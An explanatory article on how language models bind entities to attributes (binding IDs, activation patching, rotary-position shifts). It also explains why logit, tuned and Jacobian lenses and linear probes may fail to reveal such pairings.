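# How language models bind entities to attributes, and why vocabulary lenses and attribute probes miss it

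## The binding problem and the tools for reading hidden states

Binding in a language model is the linking of an attribute to the entity that has it. It matters because most texts mention several people or things of the same kind. If a story has two people and two countries in it, the model must represent which person goes with which country, as well as the people and countries themselves, to answer a question about who lives where. Researchers who look inside these models can find the people and the countries fairly easily. The pairing is harder to find, and how much harder depends a good deal on the tool they use.

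*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) mostly uses short texts like context A below. Context B swaps the countries.

Context A: "Alice lives in the capital city of France." followed by "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand."

Context B: "Alice lives in the capital city of Thailand." followed by "Bob lives in the capital city of France."

The correct answer to "Which city does Bob live in?" is Bangkok after context A and Paris after context B. But the two contexts contain the same words, each the same number of times, so a list of the concepts present would be identical for both, and anyone who had only that list could do no better than guess.

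The two contexts do differ in word order, which can confound experiments. France is the first country in context A and the second in context B, so an instrument that detected only which country came first would separate the contexts perfectly without any access to the pairing. *A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same confound in a related problem, identifying who did something to whom. Each test item is a set of four sentences in which the target person is either the doer or the recipient of the action, and appears early or late in each role. Averaging over the two positions cancels the effect of word order. The equivalent here is to add two contexts in which Bob's sentence comes first.

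A trained model can hold information in two places. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. Its activations are the numbers that it computes afresh from each text. That Paris is the capital of France is true in every text, so the weights can hold it. Where Alice lives changes from one text to the next. The model has the same weights when it processes context A as when it processes context B, yet the right answers differ, so whatever makes the difference has to be in the activations. (The weights still matter, since they hold the general procedure for making pairings and looking them up.)

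Models must represent the pairing somewhere, because they answer these questions correctly. On two-person contexts of this type, Feng and Steinhardt found that Meta's LLaMA-30B had an accuracy of 0.99 on questions about the first person and 1.00 on questions about the second, after they corrected for the model's general bias towards one slot in the text. Guessing between the two countries would give 0.5.

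### Where the problem comes from

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the problem in neural networks back to Rosenblatt in 1961. They illustrate it with a network that has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple and a green pear together activate all four units, as do a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe, in which codes that clearly represent individual objects become ambiguous when they are active together.

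Human vision has to solve the same problem and sometimes fails. People who briefly see a red O and a blue X occasionally report a blue O. *The Binding Problem* (Treisman, 1996) listed the candidate mechanisms in the brain: cells tuned to particular conjunctions of features, spatial attention, and synchronised firing across separate areas. A later review, *Feature binding, attention and object perception* (Treisman, 1998), argued that attention plays a central role. Each cell tuned to a conjunction detects one combination, such as a red apple, whereas spatial attention and synchronised firing mark features as belonging together without a separate detector for every combination.

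The main problem with dedicated detectors is that too many are needed, and the classic statement of this problem is about sentences. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then called connectionist models, could not serve as a theory of thought without symbols that combine by rules. Part of their argument concerns a proposal to represent a belief as a set of features, with roles built into the features. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally then becomes a set with members such as John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. But the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary gives the same set, because "Mary-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

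Longer features can repair this, such as a single feature for being the John who loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the network would then need about as many primitive features as the language has sentences. They cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. They do not deny that a network could implement a system of structured symbols, but they object that the symbol structure would then explain the system's behavior and the network would only be the hardware running it.

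Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposes a way to put structure directly into vectors. He treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", for example, the roles are the three positions and the fillers are, in order, *a*, *b* and *a*. Each role and each filler gets a vector. A filler is bound to its role by the tensor product of their vectors, which is a table of every number in one vector multiplied by every number in the other. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

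The method is easy to try on Alice and Bob. Let the people be the roles, with vectors *a* and *b*, and let the countries be the fillers, with vectors *F* and *T*. If one simply adds all the vectors, both contexts give *F* + *T* + *a* + *b*, which is the superposition catastrophe again. With tensor products they come out as

context A: *F* ⊗ *a* + *T* ⊗ *b*

context B: *T* ⊗ *a* + *F* ⊗ *b*

and the difference between them is (*F* − *T*) ⊗ (*a* − *b*), which is zero only if the two countries have the same vector or the two people do. Retrieval is simple too. If *a* and *b* have length one and are at right angles, multiplying the table for context A by *a* gives back *F*, because the term with *b* vanishes. The price is size: a filler vector of 1,000 numbers and a role vector of 1,000 numbers make a table of a million.

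Smolensky designed his scheme by hand, but a language model has to learn any method of binding from training. The accuracies that Feng and Steinhardt measured show that language models can bind information flexibly in simple contexts like the ones above. In 2020, Greff and colleagues had argued that existing networks could not do this, because their architecture and weights largely fix in advance how information travels. One plausible reason language models can is that their networks include attention, a component that routes information according to the text.

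### The parts of a transformer

These networks are transformers, which first split the text into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each token's position, the model keeps one long vector, called the residual stream or hidden state. It starts as a vector for the token alone. Each layer then computes something from it and adds the result back in. By the later layers, the hidden state at "France" can carry much more than the word itself, such as the fact that it names a country, that it came first, and perhaps something about Alice.

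Information moves between positions only through attention. A layer has many attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at that position and at every earlier one. It scales these dot products and turns them into weights that add up to one, which determine how much it reads from each position. The head then sums the values using those weights, and the model multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream.

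This division matters for binding because what makes a position match can be unrelated to the content the head collects there. When the question mentions Bob, a head could find the right country by an arbitrary label attached to it and retrieve "Thailand". The label would not have to correspond to a word. Much of the evidence suggests that models use labels of roughly this kind, which Feng and Steinhardt call binding IDs.

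Because heads look only backwards, the hidden state at "Alice" can't contain anything about France, which comes later. Contexts A and B are identical up to and including the first "of", so their hidden states are identical up to that point too. The hidden states can first differ at the first country, so the pairing can't be stored any earlier than that.

After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final hidden state gives that token's score, and the scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Vocabulary lenses translate hidden states from earlier layers in a similar way, turning each into a ranked list of tokens. They might miss a pairing because the vocabulary has entries for "France" and "Alice" but none for "the country that goes with Alice".

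### Decodable information and used information

A linear probe is another way to read a hidden state. A researcher collects hidden states from many texts, labels each with the property of interest, and fits a weighted sum of the vector's components to predict the label. An attribute probe predicts a property such as a country or a colour. A probe for the presence of France should give the same correct answer for contexts A and B.

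Probes take little compute to train, but it is easy to read too much into their results. If a probe does well on texts it has not seen, the property is decodable, meaning that it can be recovered from the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that early work largely assumed that the model also uses this information. But the probe and the model are separate systems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing, which a probe can pick up although nothing later in the model depends on it. If a probe does poorly, either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to extract it.

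Experiments have found this gap in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the activations flipped the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into smaller features and compared the ones a probe relied on with the ones the model's output was sensitive to. Removing the features common to both groups flipped the output far more often than removing an equal number that only the probe relied on.

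To find out what a model uses, one has to intervene on it and see whether its answer changes. The standard method is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on a target context, such as context A, and store its activations. They then run it on a source context with other people and other countries. They overwrite the activations at one place in the target, say at the first country, with those from the matching place in the source. They hold everything else in the context fixed, because otherwise the change would spread to later positions and it would be unclear which of them had produced a new answer. Then they ask about Alice. If the model still answers Paris, the activations at that place made no difference to this question. If it now answers with the capital of the source country, those activations carry the country that the model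 looks up for Alice.

Interventions are also limited. They show that a place in the model matters to the answer, but according to the vision study, they don't show whether that place holds reliable information about the task or only passes along an intermediate signal. A convincing account of binding therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

### What "invisible" can mean

The claim that a binding is invisible can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

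Most of the case for hidden bindings rests on two claims. The first, and the most modest, is that the words a vocabulary lens ranks high enough for a person to notice don't reveal who goes with which country. The second is that an attribute probe trained to recognise France and Thailand will detect both countries but not who goes with each, partly because nobody trained it on pairs.

The claim that no linear readout can find the pairing, even one trained on the pairing itself, is much stronger, but it could be true of some systems. Take contexts A and B together with the two versions in which Bob's sentence comes first. Let *x* be +1 if Alice comes first and −1 if Bob does, and let *y* be +1 if France comes first and −1 if Thailand does. Alice lives in France exactly when *xy* = +1. Suppose the hidden state held *x* along one direction, *y* along another, and nothing else relevant. A linear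 probe could read either one, but no weighted sum of *x* and *y* separates the two contexts in which Alice lives in France from the two in which she does not. A probe that can multiply *x* by *y* would separate them. Tensor products can also prevent a linear readout from finding a role, so Dawlah and colleagues include a quadratic probe.

For roles in a sentence, however, the strong claim looks false. In all three models that Dawlah and colleagues tested, the largest with 27 billion parameters, linear probes recovered who did what to whom from the full residual stream with near-perfect accuracy. The test used pairs of people that were absent from the probes' training data, so memorised names are unlikely to explain the result. Roles such as doer and receiver differ from a link between a person and a country, so this does not settle the matter for Alice and Bob. But it does mean that failing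 to see a binding in a list of words, or in the output of an attribute probe, is poor evidence that the binding is linearly unreadable.

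## What a vocabulary lens shows for a bound pair

A vocabulary lens replaces a hidden state's remaining layers with one simple step, then applies the unembedding as usual. Researchers tend to look at only the top ten or twenty-five tokens in the resulting ranking.

### Three lenses

The simplest version is the logit lens. If *h* is the hidden state and *W_U* the unembedding, it computes

softmax(*W_U* norm(*h*))

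where norm is the model's own final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. It needs no training, but it treats a state from the middle of the model as if it were a finished one. That is reasonable in late layers and goes wrong in earlier ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give the example of a prompt whose answer is "red" and which requires the model to think of Mars on the way. The logit lens found both words in the upper layers. Below about 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

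The tuned lens adds a learned map for each layer, with a matrix *A* and an offset *b*:

softmax(*W_U* norm(*Ah* + *b*))

The idea, as Oskin (2026) describes it in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, is that middle layers hold their information in rotated coordinates, and the learned map rotates it back. The difficulty is that researchers train the map to reproduce the model's final prediction, which rewards it for predicting the output early. On the Mars prompt, the map gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and pushed "Mars" down the list. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the earliest layers, nearly all of the map's advantage over the logit lens came from *b*, which is the same for every text.

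Their own Jacobian lens replaces the trained guess with measured effects. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each component of the final hidden state changes when one nudges each component of an earlier state. A nudge at position *t* can affect that position and every later one, *t*′. For each layer, the researchers average over both positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix:

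*J* = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_*t*, for *t*′ ≥ *t*

The lens is then softmax(*W_U* norm(*Jh*)). If *J* were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens again.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model must work out a known intermediate word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked that word higher than the other two did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but Gurnee and colleagues consider this a merit because the aim is to see intermediate steps. None of the lenses gives a meaningful readout in roughly the first third of the layers.

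### What the lists contain

Countries are among the things the Jacobian lens reads best. Gurnee and colleagues used prompts such as "the capital of France is" and swapped the lens's France direction with its direction for another country, such as China. The model then gave the other country's capital, language or continent in 42 of 48 trials. "France" and "Thailand" should therefore probably appear in the lists for context A. But each of those prompts was about a single country, so the experiment did not test binding.

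Each list comes from one position in one layer. When "France" tops the list for the first country in context A, a reader can tell from the sentence that it goes with Alice, but the lens doesn't show that pairing. The list could well look the same if the model had mistakenly attached France to Bob.

The lens's lists aren't even a reliable inventory of what the text contains. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which of them the lens ranked in its top 25 at each comma, in any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in the top 25 at a time. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. They take this to mean that the model was representing the category through its members. A text that names several countries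 might similarly produce a list that includes countries where nobody in the text lives.

Gurnee and colleagues caution in their limitations that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that those concepts are present, but not how they are bound together. They think it plausible that the model also composes concepts into relations or assigns them roles in ways that such a readout cannot show, and they leave finding that structure to future work. They do not present this limitation as a measured failure on bound pairs.

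### A hidden state with three coordinates

A made-up example shows how a vocabulary lens can miss a tag. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, for France, Thailand and slot. The slot coordinate is +1 if the country goes with Alice and −1 if it goes with Bob. At the word "France", the state is then (2, 0, +1) in context A and (2, 0, −1) in context B. Let the unembedding's row for "France" be (1, 0, 0) and its row for "Thailand" be (0, 1, 0). The dot products are 2 for "France" and 0 for "Thailand" in both contexts, because both rows have a zero in the slot coordinate. A probe trained on the slot coordinate would identify the pairing every time.

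In this version the slot is at right angles to every word direction, which is unlikely in a real model. The unembedding of Qwen3-8B, an open model that Garcia (2026) examined in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, has 151,936 rows of 4,096 numbers each. A direction can be at right angles to all the rows only if the rows don't span the space. With so many more rows than dimensions, they usually will span it, though they may cover some directions weakly. If they span it, a tag will shift at least some words' scores.

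We can make the example more realistic by giving the slot a small weight in every row and adding the word "country" so that the rows span all three dimensions.

| Word | Row | Score in context A | Score in context B |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0.1) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| country | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Thailand | (0, 1, −0.1) | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Every score now depends on the slot, yet the ranking is the same in both contexts and no word means "goes with Alice". (Normalisation that divides by the vector's length wouldn't change this, because the two states are equally long.)

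The slot can still be recovered from the scores. Subtracting the average score for "France" and "Thailand" from the score for "country" gives 0.2 in context A and −0.2 in context B, so a probe fitted to all the scores could find the pairing. A person loses this information by keeping only the top few words and reading them for their meaning. The toy tag is therefore invisible only in the weakest of the senses distinguished earlier.

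Applying the lens to the slot direction itself, (0, 0, 1), doesn't help much. The top word is "country", with a score of 0.2, which doesn't show that the direction marks whose country it is.

### The J-space

The Jacobian lens also has one direction for each token, the matching row of *W_U J*, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. They note that these vectors typically span the whole residual stream, so almost any hidden state can be written as a weighted sum of them, usually in many different ways. Being such a sum therefore doesn't distinguish one state from another.

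To be useful, the definition of the J-space includes only sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors with no negative weights, where *k* is usually 25 or less. Any other state has a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. The choice of *k* is somewhat arbitrary, but 25 is roughly the number of vectors found to be active above chance at one time.

In the toy example, let *J* be the identity and allow only one word. The nearest point to (2, 0, +1) is then about (2.08, 0, 0.21), a multiple of the row for "France", and the remainder is about (−0.08, 0, 0.79). For (2, 0, −1), the nearest point is about (1.88, 0, 0.19) and the remainder is about (0.12, 0, −1.19). Both J-space components are positive multiples of the row for "France", so their slot coordinates have the same sign. Nearly all of the difference between Alice's France and Bob's France is in the remainder.

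In real models, the remainder is large. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states that Gurnee and colleagues decomposed. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into a large dictionary of feature directions, and measured how many features line up with a few word directions. Excluding features that mainly trigger the next word, the share peaked at about 15%. The features that did not line up mostly handled syntax and bookkeeping. One tracks the loop variable in code that counts down, and its top words in the lens are unrelated to loops. A tag that marks which country goes with which person would be similar bookkeeping, although this is only an analogy.

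### Why averaging may hide a pointer

Averaging over contexts may be another reason the Jacobian lens misses binding. This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment described here tests it.

Suppose that by the end of a question about Bob, the hidden state holds a pointer *p*, which an attention head uses to choose between the two countries. Let *a* be the weight that the head puts on the first country and 1 − *a* the weight on the second. If it would collect *v*₁ from the first and *v*₂ from the second, it writes

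*a v*₁ + (1 − *a*) *v*₂

A small increase in *p* changes this by *a*′(*v*₁ − *v*₂), where *a*′ is the rate at which *a* changes with *p*. The head collects *F* from France and *T* from Thailand. In context A, where France comes first, the change is *a*′(*F* − *T*), which favours France if *a*′ is positive. In context B, it is *a*′(*T* − *F*), which favours Thailand if *a*′ is positive. If *a*′ is the same in both contexts, the two changes average to zero.

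Across 1,000 varied prompts, the slots hold different things, so the pointer makes different words more likely each time and its effects largely cancel or scatter. A direction that stands for France has a steadier effect, because it makes words related to France more likely in most contexts. Tags stored at the countries would have the same problem as the pointer, because tying France more closely to Bob makes "Paris" a more likely answer if the question is about Bob and a less likely one if it is about Alice.

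Derivatives also measure only the effect of small changes. With two options, *a*′ is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the head weights both countries equally and about 0.01 when it puts 99% of its weight on one. A head with nearly all its weight on one country therefore barely responds to a small change in the pointer, even if a larger change would reverse the answer.

This fits Gurnee and colleagues' reason for averaging. They write that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the word's particular use in that context, and that averaging isolates the general part. A pointer's effect is almost entirely specific to its context. Dropping the average still wouldn't produce a word for the pointer itself, because a Jacobian computed on context A alone would translate it into France or Thailand, the content it fetches.

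Some of Gurnee and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the argument but don't establish it. J-lens vectors line up strongly with the weights that determine what attention heads move, and more weakly, though still above chance, with the query and key weights, which determine which positions the heads attend to. The researchers also tried a version of the lens that holds every head's attention pattern fixed while computing the derivatives. A pointer that acts only by redirecting attention has no effect in the fixed-attention version, yet that version recovered intermediate words about as well as the standard one. A lens can therefore do well on those tests without picking up pointers.

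The cancellation may be incomplete. In ordinary text, the first person mentioned may tend to have different attributes from the second, which would leave a residue in the average. If a model represented the slot with a direction close to that of the word "first", a lens would also show that word.

### Measured cases of information that lenses miss

A test by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a model can use information that the Jacobian lens does not list. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages broken into lines of a fixed width. To continue a passage correctly, the model has to track how many characters fit on a line, and it did break its lines at about the right place. But in their worked example, no number appeared in the lens's top three at any position in the prompt, and swapping the lens's directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line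 break. When they asked the model for the line width instead, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. Results were similar across eleven passages.

If binding works the same way, a model could use a pairing without any word for it appearing, and words would appear only when a question required them. That would fit with the answer word becoming readable once the model has retrieved it.

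Garcia, also studying counting, found a large gap between a probe and the logit lens. The prompts asked Qwen3-8B questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?", with answers of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12. Garcia averaged the hidden states at the places where the animals were mentioned and trained a linear probe to predict the count from that average. The probe's R² was 0.997, which for these six counts means a typical error of about 0.2, so rounding would nearly always give the right number. The logit lens, applied to the same averaged states and choosing only among the numbers 1 to 20, was right at most 23.4% of the time, compared with about 17% for giving the same answer every time.

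No single position in the model holds that averaged state, so the last token of the prompt is a fairer place to compare. There the logit lens peaked at 41.6%, while the rounded predictions of a probe trained on a separate set of prompts, with counts from 1 to 9, were right 96.0% of the time. The two differ because the probe's direction is nearly at right angles to the unembedding's rows for numbers. The absolute cosine between them never exceeded 0.032 at any layer and averaged 0.016, against 0.013 for random directions.

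But Qwen3-8B is bad at this task. Its own output was right 38.6% of the time, even at the last layer and with only number words allowed. The model therefore also fails to use much of the information that the lens misses here. In contrast, models answer simple questions about bound pairs almost perfectly. Garcia's results show that a probe can recover information very well where a lens hardly shows it, but they are weaker evidence about information that a model uses successfully.

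Function vectors are closer to binding tags in this respect, because they change what a model does. A function vector is a direction that sets a model to a task, such as naming a country's capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed these vectors by subtracting the average hidden state on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. Nadaf then added the vector to the hidden state on new prompts and compared how often the model did the task correctly with how often the logit lens, at its best layer and without the vector, ranked the right answer in its top ten.

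The study covered 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted anything above 10% as a success. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations, and in ten only steering did. For capitals on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88.0% and the lens 5.6%. (Another table in the paper gives 66.5% for steering on this task, which still leaves a wide gap.)

Nadaf also put the function vectors through the unembedding, which is the nearest thing to reading a binding tag directly. The top fifty tokens were mostly junk such as "deo" and "aday", even for tasks where steering worked more than 90% of the time. On average, 0.3% to 3.5% of them were correct answers, depending on the model. So a direction can affect a model strongly and specifically without translating into any sensible list of words.

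The ten gaps are weaker evidence than they look. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens (five for capitals), while the lens was tested on its ranking of the answer at a single position. Nadaf also applied the lens to runs without the function vector, in which the model may not have worked out the answer. When Nadaf repeated the test with a tuned lens, 13 of 14 gaps remained, though the main table has only ten. But that lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it couldn't undo a rotation, which is the purpose of a tuned lens, according to Oskin. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

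None of these experiments applied a lens to a binding vector or to a direction for order index. Dawlah and colleagues came closest by testing whether the J-space records who did what to whom. The claim that a lens misses the pairing between Alice and France is therefore mostly inferred from the evidence for binding IDs.

The direct test would take little compute. One would multiply an estimated binding vector by *W_U* and by *W_U J*, then compare the top words with those for random vectors of the same length. Top words such as "first" and "second" would count against the claim, while incoherent tokens like those in Nadaf's results would support it.

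## Swapping and shifting activations to find the binding code

In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors by intervening on a model's activations. They hypothesized that the model gives each pair in a text an abstract binding ID, 0 for the first pair, 1 for the second and so on. The hidden state at each name or country would hold that name or country along with its ID. In context A, Alice and France would both have ID 0, and Bob and Thailand would both have ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country whose ID matches his.

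The hypothesis has at least two alternatives. The hidden state at "France" could record Alice's identity, since her name comes earlier in the text. Or the model could use no tag and find the country by its position relative to the name.

### Swapping hidden states between contexts

Suppose the source context for an interchange intervention puts Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan. In every layer, the hidden states at "Italy" replace those at "France" in context A. If the state at a country records the resident's name, the transplanted state refers to Carol, who is not in context A, and the model should have trouble answering a question about Alice. If the state records only the country and ID 0, the model should answer Rome for Alice and still Bangkok for Bob.

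LLaMA-30B behaved as the ID hypothesis predicts. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the states at one country and asked about the person paired with that country, the model gave a high probability to the new country's capital. Its answers about the other person stayed the same. When they replaced the states at a name, the model linked the new name to the old country. They also replaced the states at the token after the name, which turned out to carry binding information too. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model linked the new person to the new country. When asked about the person they had removed, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the options.

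Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. It is evidence against the model recording Alice directly in the activations at "France". But it doesn't rule out the model looking up the country by its position, because both contexts follow the same template and the transplanted country takes the same position as the old one.

### Moving hidden states to other positions

To test location, one has to move a hidden state without changing its content. The LLaMA models make this possible because of how they represent position, as do the Pythia models, another open family in the study. Neither family adds a position vector to the residual stream. Instead, each attention head rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on position, a method called rotary position embedding. The match between a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* is

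(*R_m* *W_q* *x_m*)ᵀ (*R_n* *W_k* *x_n*)

where *x* is a hidden state, *W_q* and *W_k* are the matrices that produce queries and keys, and *R* is the rotation. If one replaces *R_n* with the rotation for some other position, the heads treat the state as if it stood there, although *x_n* itself is the same as before.

Feng and Steinhardt used this to shift the two names, one position at a time, until they had swapped places, and then did the same with the countries. If the model had relied entirely on position, its answers would have reversed by the end. Instead, the probabilities hardly changed when the names moved, and changed slightly and gradually when the countries moved.

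The gradual change looks like a general preference for later words. Moving a country to a later position made it more likely whichever person the question was about, so the change is weak evidence of which country the model binds to which person. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that this happens because rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to tokens far from the question. They correct for it by subtracting each country's median log probability across the questions, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. The accuracies reported here include this correction.

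### Shifting the tag and leaving the word in place

The swaps show that a country's hidden state carries a portable tag, but they move the tag and the country together. To change the tag alone, one needs to know how the model combines the two. Feng and Steinhardt tested the simplest possibility, addition. For a country *a* in pair *k*, the hidden state would be

Γ(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

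where *f*(*a*) stands for the country and *b*(*k*) is the binding vector for that pair. Names have a code of the same form with their own *f* and *b*. A binding ID is therefore a pair of vectors, one for the name and one for the attribute, and the two need not look alike.

Nobody can recover *b*(0) and *b*(1) individually from such sums, since adding a constant vector to every *f* and subtracting it from every *b* would leave all the sums unchanged. But their difference is recoverable:

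Δ = *b*(1) − *b*(0)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging the hidden states at the second country over 500 samples and subtracting the average at the first. The countries varied at random, so the *f* terms cancel on average. They estimated a separate difference for names in the same way.

In context A, the code for the countries is

France: *f*(France) + *b*(0)

Thailand: *f*(Thailand) + *b*(1)

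Now add Δ at "France" and subtract it at "Thailand". The result is

France: *f*(France) + *b*(1)

Thailand: *f*(Thailand) + *b*(0)

Swapping the countries' IDs leaves both countries in place and still recognisable. But Alice's ID, 0, now matches Thailand's, so the model should say that she lives in Bangkok and that Bob lives in Paris. Swapping the names' IDs as well gives Alice ID 1, the same as France, so the model should return to its original answers.

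Feng and Steinhardt call these edits mean interventions. They measured how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that was correct for the original text:

| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange IDs on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange IDs on the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange IDs on both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
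| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero means that the model nearly always chose the other person's country. If an edit only damaged the binding, the model would guess between the two countries, and accuracy would fall to about 0.5. The recovery when both sides change is also hard to explain as damage, because it took twice as many edits as either reversal.

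The random vectors show that the direction of the push matters as well as its size, but not that everything in Δ is a binding code. An average difference between the first and second country includes whatever tends to differ between those two positions in the text, even if the model never uses it for binding.

The averaging removes information about individual countries, so Δ shouldn't represent any one of them, and applying a vocabulary lens to Δ shouldn't produce a country name.

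The additive code also makes the pairing hard to read from a single position. The tag at "France" marks the country as part of pair 0 but doesn't identify Alice, so one has to compare it with the tag on her name. If the tags are +1 and −1, comparing them means taking their product, which no weighted sum of the tags can reproduce. A linear probe could still recover the pairing in a real model if the model also stores it in some other form.

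### The geometry of binding vectors

A model might have a small fixed set of IDs, or it might accept any vector in some region of its activation space as an ID. To find out, Feng and Steinhardt first subtracted Δ from the second pair in a two-person context, which gave both pairs the same ID. Accuracy fell to chance because nothing distinguished the pairs. They then added a candidate vector to each pair and checked whether accuracy recovered. The candidates were weighted sums of two difference vectors estimated from three-person contexts. They ran this test on LLaMA-13B for computational reasons.

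Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two candidates were close together but was consistently high when they were far apart, even for weighted sums with negative coefficients, which lie well outside the region between the IDs the model itself had produced. So the model can use IDs it may never assign on its own, provided they differ enough.

A code with a notion of distance suits attention because dot products determine where a head reads. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain heads compare binding vectors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) later described a subspace of queries and keys that matches entities by order.

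### Transfer between tasks, and an exception

If binding vectors are independent of the words they tag, vectors from one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on three-person versions of the capitals task. They subtracted the task's own difference vectors to erase the binding information, then added difference vectors from a different task. Guessing among the three countries is correct with probability 0.33.

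| Where the added vectors came from | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 |
| Capitals, with all the names before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Nowhere (no vectors added) | 0.30 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |

The second row uses sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." A name and its country don't have a clause to themselves here, so the tag can't simply mark words that share a sentence. Results are much worse on the biographies, though still better than chance. Attributes there are typically a sentence long. Feng and Steinhardt's method edits only one place in each attribute, and they had not expected it to work well on the attribute side of that task.

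The edited bindings also support further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65B, the context says which countries two people live in, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person in Edinburgh likes rust. To say which colour someone likes, the model must get from the person to the country, the capital and then the colour. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people without intervention, between 0.24 and 0.28 after an exchange on one side, and 0.71 and 0.77 after an exchange on both. If an edit reversed every answer, an accuracy of 0.73 would fall to 0.27, so the edits seem to have changed the binding about as thoroughly as the model's error rate allows.

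Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better as the models grew. But they also found an exception, a multiple-choice task in which the options come before the film review that the model must classify. One version of the prompt labels "Negative" as C and "Positive" as A, and another swaps the letters. LLaMA-30B couldn't do this task, so they used Tulu-13B, which was further trained to follow instructions.

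"Negative" comes first in both versions, so under the ID hypothesis its hidden states should hold the same word and the same ID in each, and copying them from one version to the other should change nothing. But copying the states at the end of the option text, the fragment "ative" and the whitespace after it, was almost enough to reverse the model's choice of letter. Those states must have contained the letter or something equivalent to it. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, where one member of the pair is stored at the other. The swapping experiment ruled this out for capitals. A method that looks only for binding IDs would miss direct binding, but an ordinary probe for the letter, applied at the option text, might well find it.

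### An index for order of introduction

Feng and Steinhardt number their IDs from 0 in the order the pairs appear, but this is a labelling convention and doesn't establish what the vectors encode. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the vectors encode the pairs' order, which they call the ordering ID.

Their texts describe seven objects in seven boxes, beginning for example "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the hidden state at the box's letter in that last sentence across 1,000 samples and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly at layer 8, the states lined up along one direction in the order the boxes had first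 appeared. The analysis was not given this order, so it did not find the direction by fitting labels.

A direction that correlates with order might still have no effect on the answer. To test this, Dai and colleagues asked about the first box and pushed the hidden state along the direction in equal steps. If the direction holds the index that the model looks up, one step should produce the second object, two steps the third, and so on. In the coffee example, the objects in order were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. After one to six steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. Five of the six answers matched the prediction, and the third step gave map instead of coat, the next object in the list.

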